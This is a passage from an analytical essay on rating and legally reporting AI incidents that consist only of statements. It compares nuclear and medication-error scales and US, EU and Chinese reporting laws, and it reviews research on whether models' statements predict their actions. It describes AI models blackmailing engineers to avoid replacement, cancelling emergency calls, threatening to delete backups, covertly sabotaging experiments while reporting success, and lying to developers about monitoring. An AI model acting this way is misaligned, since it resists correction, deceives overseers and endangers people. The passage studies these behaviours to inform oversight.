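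INES also shows a drawback of combining several criteria into one number. An event's final rating is the highest it receives for harm to people and the environment, for failed radiological barriers, or for damage to defence in depth. A level 3 can therefore mean that people received a dangerous dose or that nobody received any, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### How far did the error get?

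A widely used index for medication errors is based partly on how close an error came to the patient. The current version, from the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022), has nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error. In category B, an error occurred but did not reach the patient. In category C, it reached the patient but did no harm, and in category D, the patient needed monitoring or treatment to make sure it did no harm. Categories E to H cover increasing harm, and category I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

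The three invented events fall into different categories on this index. Event A resembles category A, since the agent has not yet done anything to the backups. Event B fits category B if a plan to mislead counts as an error, because the agent abandoned the plan before it reached the user. Event C is at least category C, since the user received the false claim. The index specifies that an error of omission reaches the patient, so the failure to save the files would also count as reaching the user.

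However, this puts the false claim about saved files above the threat to delete an organisation's backups. The index records how far an error got, and its lower categories don't reflect how bad the result would have been. A pharmacist who catches the wrong vitamin and one who catches the wrong chemotherapy drug both report a category B. The approach works well for misleading claims, which do their damage by reaching someone, but less well for threats, which reach their target immediately while the harm they describe may still be far off.

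### The probability of the accident that did not happen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which dates from 1979, quantifies how close a reactor came to disaster. It estimates the conditional probability of core damage, which is the probability that the reactor's fuel would be damaged, given what went wrong. Analysts start with a model of the plant that contains the possible sequences of failures and a probability for each one. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave the rest at its usual failure rate and recalculate.

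A simplified example shows why this works for harmless events. Suppose a plant loses outside power and needs at least one of its two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 2,500. If one generator was already broken, the chance of losing all power was 1 in 50. The broken generator made a blackout fifty times more likely, even if the other one started normally and nobody noticed a difference.

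When a fault goes undiscovered for months without any emergency, analysts calculate how much it increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the probability is at least about one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The lining held, but the programme estimated that the damage had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

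### A version for AI agents

The same reasoning can produce a rating for a statement-only event:

**rated risk = P(harm | statement, permissions) × size of the harm**

The first term is the probability that the harm occurs, given what the system stated and what it has permission to do. When the harm requires the agent to act, this probability is the product of two others:

P(harm | statement, permissions) = P(attempt | statement, permissions) × P(success | attempt, permissions)

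The chance of an attempt depends mainly on the model and on whether the condition attached to a threat ever arises. The chance of success depends mainly on the agent's surroundings. Here is the calculation for Event A, with one version in which the agent can write to the backups and one in which it can only read them. **All the numbers are illustrative.**

| | Write access | Read-only access |
|---|---|---|
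| Chance that the agent attempts the deletion | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 50% | 1% |
| Cost of losing the backups | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Rated risk | $5,000 | $100 |

The chance of success with read-only access is above zero because agents sometimes get around such limits, as Codex did.

The threat accounts for only part of the $5,000, since an agent with write access poses some risk even if it never threatens anyone. Suppose similar agents that have made no threat attempt a deletion 0.5% of the time. The risk was then $1,250 before the threat, and the threat adds $3,750. The nuclear programme makes the same kind of subtraction for hidden faults. If agents that make threats were no more likely to act than other agents, the threat would add nothing, and the operator's problem would be the write access.

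The risk also depends on how long the agent keeps its access after the threat. An operator who removes that access after an hour has accepted much less risk than one who leaves it in place for a year, during which somebody may try to replace the agent.

The obvious weakness is the 2% chance of an attempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable records for agents that make threats. Someone who admits to knowing very little might put the chance anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. With write access, the rated risk would then range from $25 to $25,000. An organisation that published the $5,000 figure without this range would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

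The formula is still useful for comparisons in which the unknown number cancels out. In the table, write access makes the risk fifty times greater, whether the chance of an attempt is 2% or 0.02%. The operator can therefore conclude, without knowing how large the risk is, that removing write access would eliminate about 98% of it. This assumes that the agent is equally likely to make an attempt with or without write access, which may be wrong if an agent with read-only access detects that it can't succeed and doesn't try.

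Stix and colleagues recommend something similar for loss of control in general. Their recommendations concentrate on what people can inspect and change (where a system is deployed, what it could affect and what it is authorised to do), because researchers understand so little about models' capabilities and propensities. A rating based only on those factors would be easier to defend than one that includes a guess about the model. But it would discard whatever information the statement contains, because every agent with write access would get the same rating, even those that had never threatened anybody.

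Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size can also hide an important difference. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 both give an expected loss of $10,000, but few people would treat them alike. It is therefore better to publish the probability and the size alongside their product. The size must also be a real quantity, such as a sum of money. A level on the observatory's scale won't work, because a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2. INES levels are closer to workable, since a tenfold fall in probability roughly offsets a rise of one level.

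### Separate ratings for harm, potential and evidence

Several schemes already separate actual harm from potential harm, or harm from evidence. An older CSET scale on the AI Incident Database site gives harm that "nearly occurred" the same severity as harm that did occur, and a separate field records whether it occurred. Perset and Aranda propose one scale for actual harm, rising from AI incident to serious AI incident to AI disaster, and another for potential harm, rising from AI hazard to serious AI hazard. The observatory separates harm from evidence but has no rating for potential harm. Combining these schemes gives each event separate ratings for actual harm, potential harm and evidence.

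| | Realised harm | Potential harm | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event A:** threat to delete backups | Observatory: 0, or up to 3 if it forced protective work. MIT tracker: negligible, unless it distressed the operator. Loss-of-control degrees: below deviation, unless it caused work | OECD: hazard, or serious hazard if something critical depends on the backups. INES method: high if no other safeguard exists. Formula: $5,000 or $100 in the illustration | Observatory: probably 5 or more out of 9. Strong that the agent made the threat, weak that it would act |
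| **Event B:** abandoned plan to hide a failed test | Observatory: 0. MIT tracker: negligible. Loss-of-control degrees: below deviation | OECD: hazard at most. Medication index: A or B. Low for this test, higher if the agent also tests something safety-critical | Observatory: probably below 5. The plan is in writing, but the reasoning text may not reflect what drove the agent |
| **Event C:** false claim to have saved files | Observatory: 1, or 2 if the user had to correct it. MIT tracker: negligible. Loss-of-control degrees: probably deviation | OECD: hazard. Medication index: C or D. At most the value of the files | Observatory: probably below 5. Strong that the claim was false, weak that it was more than a mistake |

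The events differ little in the realised-harm column, where Event C ranks slightly higher. In the potential-harm column, Event A ranks first if the agent has write access and the backups are worth more than the user's files. If the agent has read-only access and there is a second copy, Event A could easily rank below Event C.

The evidence column has to cover both whether an agent made a threat and whether it would have acted on it. A transcript can prove the first while revealing very little about the second, so a high evidence score from the observatory shouldn't much raise anyone's estimate of the chance of an attempt.

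The main argument against three ratings is that people want a single one. The IAEA describes INES as a tool for communicating with the media and the public, and "level 3" fits in a headline more easily than three separate judgements. An organisation that needs a single number could follow INES by publishing the highest of its three ratings, capping it for events that did no harm, and keep all three in its records.

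Potential harm is also easy to exaggerate, since almost any threat can lead to disaster if you imagine enough steps in between. INES limits this by tying the rating to what the site could release, so a small medical source never gets the same rating as a reactor. The equivalent for an agent is to rate the worst outcome that is realistic under its current permissions. A threat from a coding assistant would then be rated by the harm a coding assistant could do, even if the same model might one day run part of a power grid.

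Separate ratings are also easier to revise. The IAEA advises raters to issue a provisional rating promptly and correct it later. If the operator in Event A removes the agent's write access on the day of the threat, the potential harm falls from then on, but the realised harm and the evidence do not change. If the access logs later show that the agent had tried and failed to open the backup folder, the evidence that it would act becomes much stronger, and the event was never statement-only.

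## Which statements must be reported by law?

Statement-only events almost never have to be reported by law, because most laws on AI incidents require a death, an injury or some other serious outcome. The main exception is a clause in California's SB 53 about models that deceive their own developers, which New York and Illinois have copied. China's rules make some kinds of output reportable whatever their outcome. A company with a legal duty to report must decide whether an event qualifies, usually within days, whereas an operator can give a threat three separate ratings and revise them later.

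| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds to believe, that an incident occurred | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after having grounds to believe it | Starts 1 January 2027 |
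| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive events | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| China, 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers of services to the public | No fixed number of days | In force |

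The three American laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a few companies do this. A business that only uses such a model has no duty to report under these laws, even if its AI agent threatens staff.

### California's four kinds of incident

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines four kinds:

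1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. deception by a frontier model against its developer, under several further conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer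 or user.

The first three kinds of incident all require harm, and a frightening message would rarely cause enough of it. "Bodily injury" does not naturally cover fear. Extortion is on the list of crimes, so blackmail by an AI agent could count, but only on a scale that few blackmailers reach. Even the break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 would not obviously qualify, because nobody reported any injuries or damage close to $1 billion.

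According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), changes made to the bill in response to opponents included limiting some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The committee does not name the categories, but they are presumably the first and third, which now require death or bodily injury. As a result, the theft of a model's weights does not have to be reported until it causes death or bodily injury.

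The committee's synopsis counts the 15 days from the incident, whereas the enacted law counts them from when the developer discovers it. A developer would learn of an explosion the day it happened but could take months to discover a lie, so the committee's deadline for reporting a lie would often have passed before anyone knew about it.

A 24-hour deadline also applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Even a credible and urgent threat to kill someone is reportable only if it fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, although the developer may still have reason to contact the police, because of other laws or common sense.

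### Could a lie alone be enough?

The fourth kind of incident has no requirement of harm. It has five other requirements, and most statements fail at least one.

| Wording in SB 53 | A statement that fails this requirement |
|---|---|
| "uses deceptive techniques" | An open threat, or a plan to lie that the model abandons |
| "against the frontier developer" | A lie told only to a customer |
| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | An invented citation in a memo for the developer's marketing team |
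| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | A lie in a test built to find out whether the model would lie |
| "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | A lie that conceals a skipped test of the developer's billing page |

But a lie can meet all five. Suppose a developer uses its model to read the transcripts of other copies at work and flag any sabotage. The reviewing model finds a copy that has been weakening the security around the model's weights, but reports that the transcripts show no sabotage. This false report changes only what the engineers believe, so it is a statement-only event. It also deceives the developer and defeats a monitoring system outside any test, and the weakened security could help a model escape control. A developer that discovered the lie would have a strong reason to report it, even if engineers had repaired the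 security before anyone exploited the weakness.

The clause does not cover open threats, because they deceive nobody. It would not have applied if the reviewing model had announced that it would refuse to flag sabotage. The distinction makes some sense, because a developer can respond to a threat, but has no chance to respond to a lie that succeeds. However, the announcement might be just as good a sign as a lie that the model is dangerous.

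The words "to subvert" can describe a result, as in "she used a ladder to reach the roof", or only an aim, as in "he lied to avoid a fine". If the clause requires success, a developer need not report a lie that it saw through immediately. If an aim is enough, someone has to decide what the language model's aim was.

The broader reading seems better because courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings include keeping the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A lie that failed because one engineer happened to check the logs is an emerging risk. The developer could avoid most of the argument about intentions by asking whether the statement would have defeated a control if people had believed it.

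The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. If a model lies about its monitoring during a test of its programming ability, the exclusion doesn't apply. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted a benchmark's answer key in a test that was not about deception. If it had then lied to Anthropic about how it got the answers, the exclusion would probably not have applied. That doesn't settle whether such a lie would have demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

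The state can still learn from other documents about lies in tests that the exclusion does cover. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Their published safety frameworks must address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A worrying lie in a test should therefore affect these documents, but as evidence about a risk and with no 15-day deadline.

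The last requirement leaves developers the most room for judgement. SB 53 sets no threshold for a "materially increased" risk and no baseline to measure the increase against. Putting a number on the threat in Event A already required guessing how often agents carry out their threats, and a developer would have to make a similar guess about catastrophes with even less evidence. One engineer could reasonably conclude that any deliberate deception about monitoring meets the requirement, since evading control is one of the three routes to catastrophe, while another could object that the model in question isn't capable of injuring 50 people.

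The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an interest in the answer. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a failure to report, but only from developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face that penalty. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they are unlikely to see a lie that a model told inside an AI company. Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents are more likely to see it, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law.

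There is little public evidence of how developers interpret the clause. Their incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due from 1 January 2027.

### New York's broader definition and its replacement

New York's legislature initially chose a definition that would have covered more statements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required large developers to report "safety incidents". These included critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through certain weapons or through crimes by a model acting alone. They also included four other kinds of event, even if no one was harmed, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

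| Event | Original RAISE Act | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| A model does something that no user requested | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Reportable if it fits the deception clause or causes the required harm |
| Someone steals the weights, or they escape | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| A technical or administrative control fails critically | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Reportable if it fits the deception clause or causes the required harm |
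| Someone uses the model without authorisation | Reportable with evidence of increased risk | Reportable if it causes the required harm |

The first row matters most for threats. An agent with access to a power grid's control software might tell an engineer, unprompted, that it will cut off a city's power if the company replaces it. The agent's access makes the threat plausible evidence of a serious risk. The developer would have had to report the threat within 72 hours under the original act, but would not have to under the amended act, because the agent made the threat openly and nobody has been injured.

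However, the original wording didn't clearly separate dangerous behaviour from the many things agents constantly do that no user specifically requested, such as opening an extra file or trying a second method when the first fails. It relied almost entirely on the phrase about demonstrable evidence, which the act didn't explain. Cautious developers might have sent the state many trivial reports, while less cautious ones might have sent none.

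Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it to match California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's four kinds of incident, including the deception clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the definitions of catastrophic risk are also identical. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

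New York's legislators kept a shorter reporting deadline than Governor Hochul proposed. According to City & State New York (2025), she had proposed giving developers 15 days and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The amended act gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Reasonable belief makes more difference for deception than for other kinds of incident. A developer usually knows whether somebody has died, but it may never be certain that a model deceived it, because an ordinary error could produce the same false report. Under California's law, a developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident while its engineers are still debating the explanation. That argument is weaker in New York, where the reporting period begins once the developer has strong grounds for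 suspicion. But the lower standard of proof applies only to whether a defined incident took place and does not widen the definition.

The "or" between New York's two starting points is a little careless, since a developer might try to choose the later one. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, avoids this problem by starting its 72 hours only from reasonable belief. It requires the developer to notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Its deception clause is the same as California's.

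The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Digital Policy Alert records that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The act and its reporting duty take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before large developers must publish safety frameworks and commission independent audits. The audits could eventually help address deception, because auditors will examine a developer's internal controls and whether it follows its procedures for identifying critical safety incidents.

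The three states' laws could still diverge. New York's and Illinois's agencies must produce annual reports that include any recommended changes to their laws, starting in 2028 and 2029. Every year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of an incident.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

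The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the deception clause. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
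- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the European definition, a statement can be the malfunction, and the word "indirectly" covers harm that results when a person acts on it. If a medical system gives a doctor a false result and the treatment seriously injures the patient, the false result has led to a serious incident. One death is enough, so the European definition covers many harms from statements that the American laws do not. A single death after a conversation with a chatbot is far below California's catastrophic threshold and may not involve any loss of control. But the American laws can cover a lie to a developer that causes no harm, which the European definition does not.

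Fundamental rights are a partial exception to the need for harm, because some statements breach the obligations that protect these rights without an identifiable victim. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered a public statement by the director of Feryn, a Belgian company, that the company would not recruit immigrants as fitters. The court held that such a statement was direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward. By the same reasoning, if a company's recruitment system told applicants that it screened out an ethnic group, the message could arguably be a serious incident. A false claim about saved files would not be, since it doesn't breach a law protecting fundamental rights.

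Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must tell the national authorities that supervise products on the market about serious incidents. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and certain safety functions, so an ordinary coding assistant usually falls outside it.

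Companies have complained that the definition is hard to apply. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. In September 2025 the European Commission introduced draft guidance and a reporting template in a consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, one of the purposes the draft gives for Article 73 is to warn the authorities early. This warning comes after the first victim has been harmed, so it can only help people who might suffer the same harm later.

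The dates have also become confusing. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the duty began on 2 August 2026, but the EU has amended the act. Its requirements for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), says the act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

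Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed provisions seem to include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027, even if its own starting date has passed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only gained the EU time.

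Developers of the most capable models already have a separate duty under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system.

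The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories commit to an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Harm to health includes both mental and physical harm, which matters for threats and for chatbots that encourage self-harm.

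The code also counts the theft of a model's weights, or a model's copying of its own weights, as a cybersecurity breach. This applies even if no one is injured as a result, so the code covers some thefts that SB 53 does not. A model's threat to copy its weights would not be a breach, but it might still belong in the developer's risk assessment, because the code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of their models.

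### Reportable output in China

China requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content they discover, whether or not anyone believed it or was harmed by it. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, the provider must also stop generating and transmitting the content and correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model. Illegal content includes incitement to overthrow the state, promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "false and harmful information" that other laws prohibit.

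In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a voluntary guide to emergencies involving generative AI. The guide lists harmful content as a type of security incident, alongside cyberattacks and data leaks, and grades incidents by severity. Harmful output alone can therefore be an incident in China, but not under the American or European definitions.

The Chinese rules are not a good way to detect dangerous agents, because they apply according to whether the words are illegal, while the deception clause depends on what the words indicate about the model. A banned political slogan from a chatbot creates a duty to report, although it may reveal nothing about whether the model would evade control. An agent that falsely assures its developer that the monitoring is working may have produced no illegal content. The 2023 measures also exclude systems that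 a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, and those are the systems most likely to deceive their developers.

### Is the deception clause still the only exception?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared the EU AI Act with SB 53 in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They concluded that only SB 53's deception clause works as a trigger without confirmed harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights in the EU. Their conclusion is a sound reading of those two laws.

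Gomez and colleagues cite the wrong definition of a critical safety incident. Theirs comes from section 1107 of California's Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers, and it includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death, bodily injury or property damage. The definition that governs developers' reports is in the Business and Professions Code and leaves out property damage, so the duty to report is even narrower than they suggest. This doesn't affect their main finding, because the deception clause is nearly the same in both definitions.

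New York and Illinois now have California's clause too. This widens its geographical reach more than its substance, because the same few companies will mostly be reporting the same lies in more states. The EU's code and China's measures are better counterexamples. Under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported even if it causes no injury, although one could fairly call the breach itself a harm. China's rule on illegal content applies even without harm, but Gomez and colleagues were not examining Chinese law.

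They argue for reporting triggers that don't require harm because a developer can often see the dangerous event but not its consequences. A company may know that someone has stolen its model's weights and never learn what the thief did with them. If the duty to report begins only when an injury occurs, the company best placed to warn the authorities may not be required to do so.

Deception of a developer is different because the developer can learn what happened without outside information, though it still has to detect the lie. As with threats found in tests, the companies that look hardest will have the most to report.

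Gomez and colleagues also point out that SB 53 has no provision for adding up related events. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", so if a model told its developer a hundred small lies about its work, each one could fall below the threshold. The deception clause does refer to "techniques" in the plural, which leaves some room to treat a sustained pattern as one incident, and a developer that took the clause seriously would consider the whole pattern.

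### The three events under each law

| | Event A: threat to delete backups | Event B: abandoned plan to hide a failed test | Event C: false claim to have saved files |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, New York and Illinois** | No. The threat was open, and its target was an operator | No. The agent reported honestly | No. The assistant misled a user, and the risk was small |
| **New York's original act** | Only if the backups were so important that the threat showed a greater risk of critical harm | Almost certainly not | No |
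| **EU, Article 73** | No. None of the listed outcomes occurred | No | No |
| **EU, Article 55 and the code** | No, unless the threat seriously harmed the operator's health | No | No |
| **China, 2023 measures** | Unlikely, and outside the rules if the agent is an internal tool | No | Unlikely, since an error about files is not normally illegal content |

None of the laws in force, or due in January 2027, clearly requires a report of any of the three events. The lack of a requirement is easy to defend for Event C, because such mistakes are too common to report one by one. It is harder to defend for Event A, because the laws now in force would not require a report of an open threat, whether it was to a hospital's records or to a collection of holiday photographs.

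Small changes to the facts can reverse some of these answers. If the assistant in Event C worked for an AI developer's safety team, and the files were logs the team needed to monitor a dangerous model, the same false sentence might be a critical safety incident, depending on whether the assistant was deceiving the team or had made a mistake. No one could tell which from the sentence alone.

Event B comes close to meeting the deception clause if the agent works for its own developer and the failed test is of a system for shutting models down. If the agent had carried out its plan, the developer would have received a false report about one of its most important controls. But the agent told the truth, so it used no deceptive technique, and the plan in its chain of thought creates no duty to report. There would also be no duty to report if a monitor read the plan and stopped the agent before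 it could send the false report, even though the developer would have learned something important about its model.

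## How well do a model's statements predict its actions?

A developer that found the plan in Event B would want to know how likely the agent was to hide the next failed test. Research so far suggests that the answer depends on the kind of statement. A model's general account of how it would behave predicts very little. A plan written just before acting is more informative, but models often misbehave without writing one. For open threats like the one in Event A, the most useful comparison would be how much more often agents do something harmful after threatening it than without a threat, but nobody appears to have measured this.

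Predictions based on statements can fail in two ways.

| | The harmful act follows | No harmful act follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The system stated it beforehand** | A useful warning | Statement without action (a false alarm) |
| **The system did not state it** | Action without a statement (a missed warning) | Nothing to report |

A threat is a reason to worry more only if agents that make threats are more likely to act than agents that don't. Collecting threats can't show this on its own, because someone also has to count the threats that weren't carried out and the acts that came without a threat.

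### Anthropic's blackmail tests

The best-known evidence on threats comes from the tests that the OECD's monitor labelled a hazard. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) describes the first version, in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

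Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. It also tried a more extreme scenario in which the executive planning the replacement was trapped in a dangerously hot server room with little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces charts that give both rates for five models, each based on 100 runs.

| Model | Sent a blackmail threat | Cancelled the emergency call |
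|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Of the five models, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate but the highest rate of cancelling the call and letting the executive die. Five models are far too few to rule out a connection, but these figures don't support using a model's readiness to threaten to predict its readiness to do something worse.

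Critics objected that the scenarios left the models almost no other option. Anthropic agreed that it had deliberately closed off other ways for the models to achieve their goals, and said that models preferred ethical means when they had them. It also acknowledged that its prompts put the important facts next to each other, which may have made the affair look like something the model was supposed to use. These are good reasons not to treat the 96% blackmail rate as a forecast for an ordinary office, where an agent can usually complain to someone. Anthropic also knew of no real cases at the time. The artificial setup is a weaker objection to the claim that these models would blackmail someone under some conditions.

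In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 was also asked to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed about 55% of the time when its chain of thought stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. Tests may therefore make models look safer than they are, but the runs were grouped by what the model stated, so they may have differed in other ways. For example, the model may have noticed how contrived the emails were only when it was already reasoning more carefully. To find out, researchers would need to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same.

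In the blackmail tests, the model took an action when it sent the threat with an email tool. The event is still statement-only under the working rule, because the email changed only what the engineer believed and felt. The blackmail rates therefore measure how often models make threats, not how often they would have revealed the affair if the engineer had refused. Even a 96% rate can't be used as the chance of an attempt in the earlier risk formula.

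### After Anthropic changed its training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think the model, in an unfamiliar scenario with tools, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test about sabotaging research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

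Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and the AI only gave advice.

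Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). That is a large improvement, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios that resemble a test can remove the measured behaviour without making the model much better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training can therefore remove a model's threats but leave other misconduct in place, so a lack of threats is less reassuring.

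Later tests found misconduct without a threat. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory, where they had to run an experiment they had earlier objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly, for example by changing the experiment so that it had no real effect and then reporting that it had completed successfully. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, though most sometimes interfered openly.

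The scenario's background supplied the earlier objection, so the models did not come up with it themselves. Still, much the same objection preceded secret sabotage in some runs, open interference in others and full compliance in the rest. An operator who knew only that the agent had objected could not have predicted what it would do next.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These results don't show the large gap that Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, but the sample is very small. Lynch and colleagues also caution against ranking models by these results, because they developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and looking for failures.

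### Promises and self-descriptions

An operator could ask an agent what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate such answers are. They ran models through nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure and misusing tools, and asked each model to predict its own rate of each behavior. For example, they asked how often it would abandon a correct answer in a given subject if the user disagreed.

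The models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at 0.35. The answers seem to contain some information about how AI assistants behave in general and almost none about how they differ from one another. Models also understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of other models, with a correlation of 0.53.

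Promises can also have no predictive value even when models usually keep them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised strong compliance with their instructions in every run, then broke the promise under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. The models kept about 95% of their promises, but they promised just as firmly in the runs where they later disobeyed.

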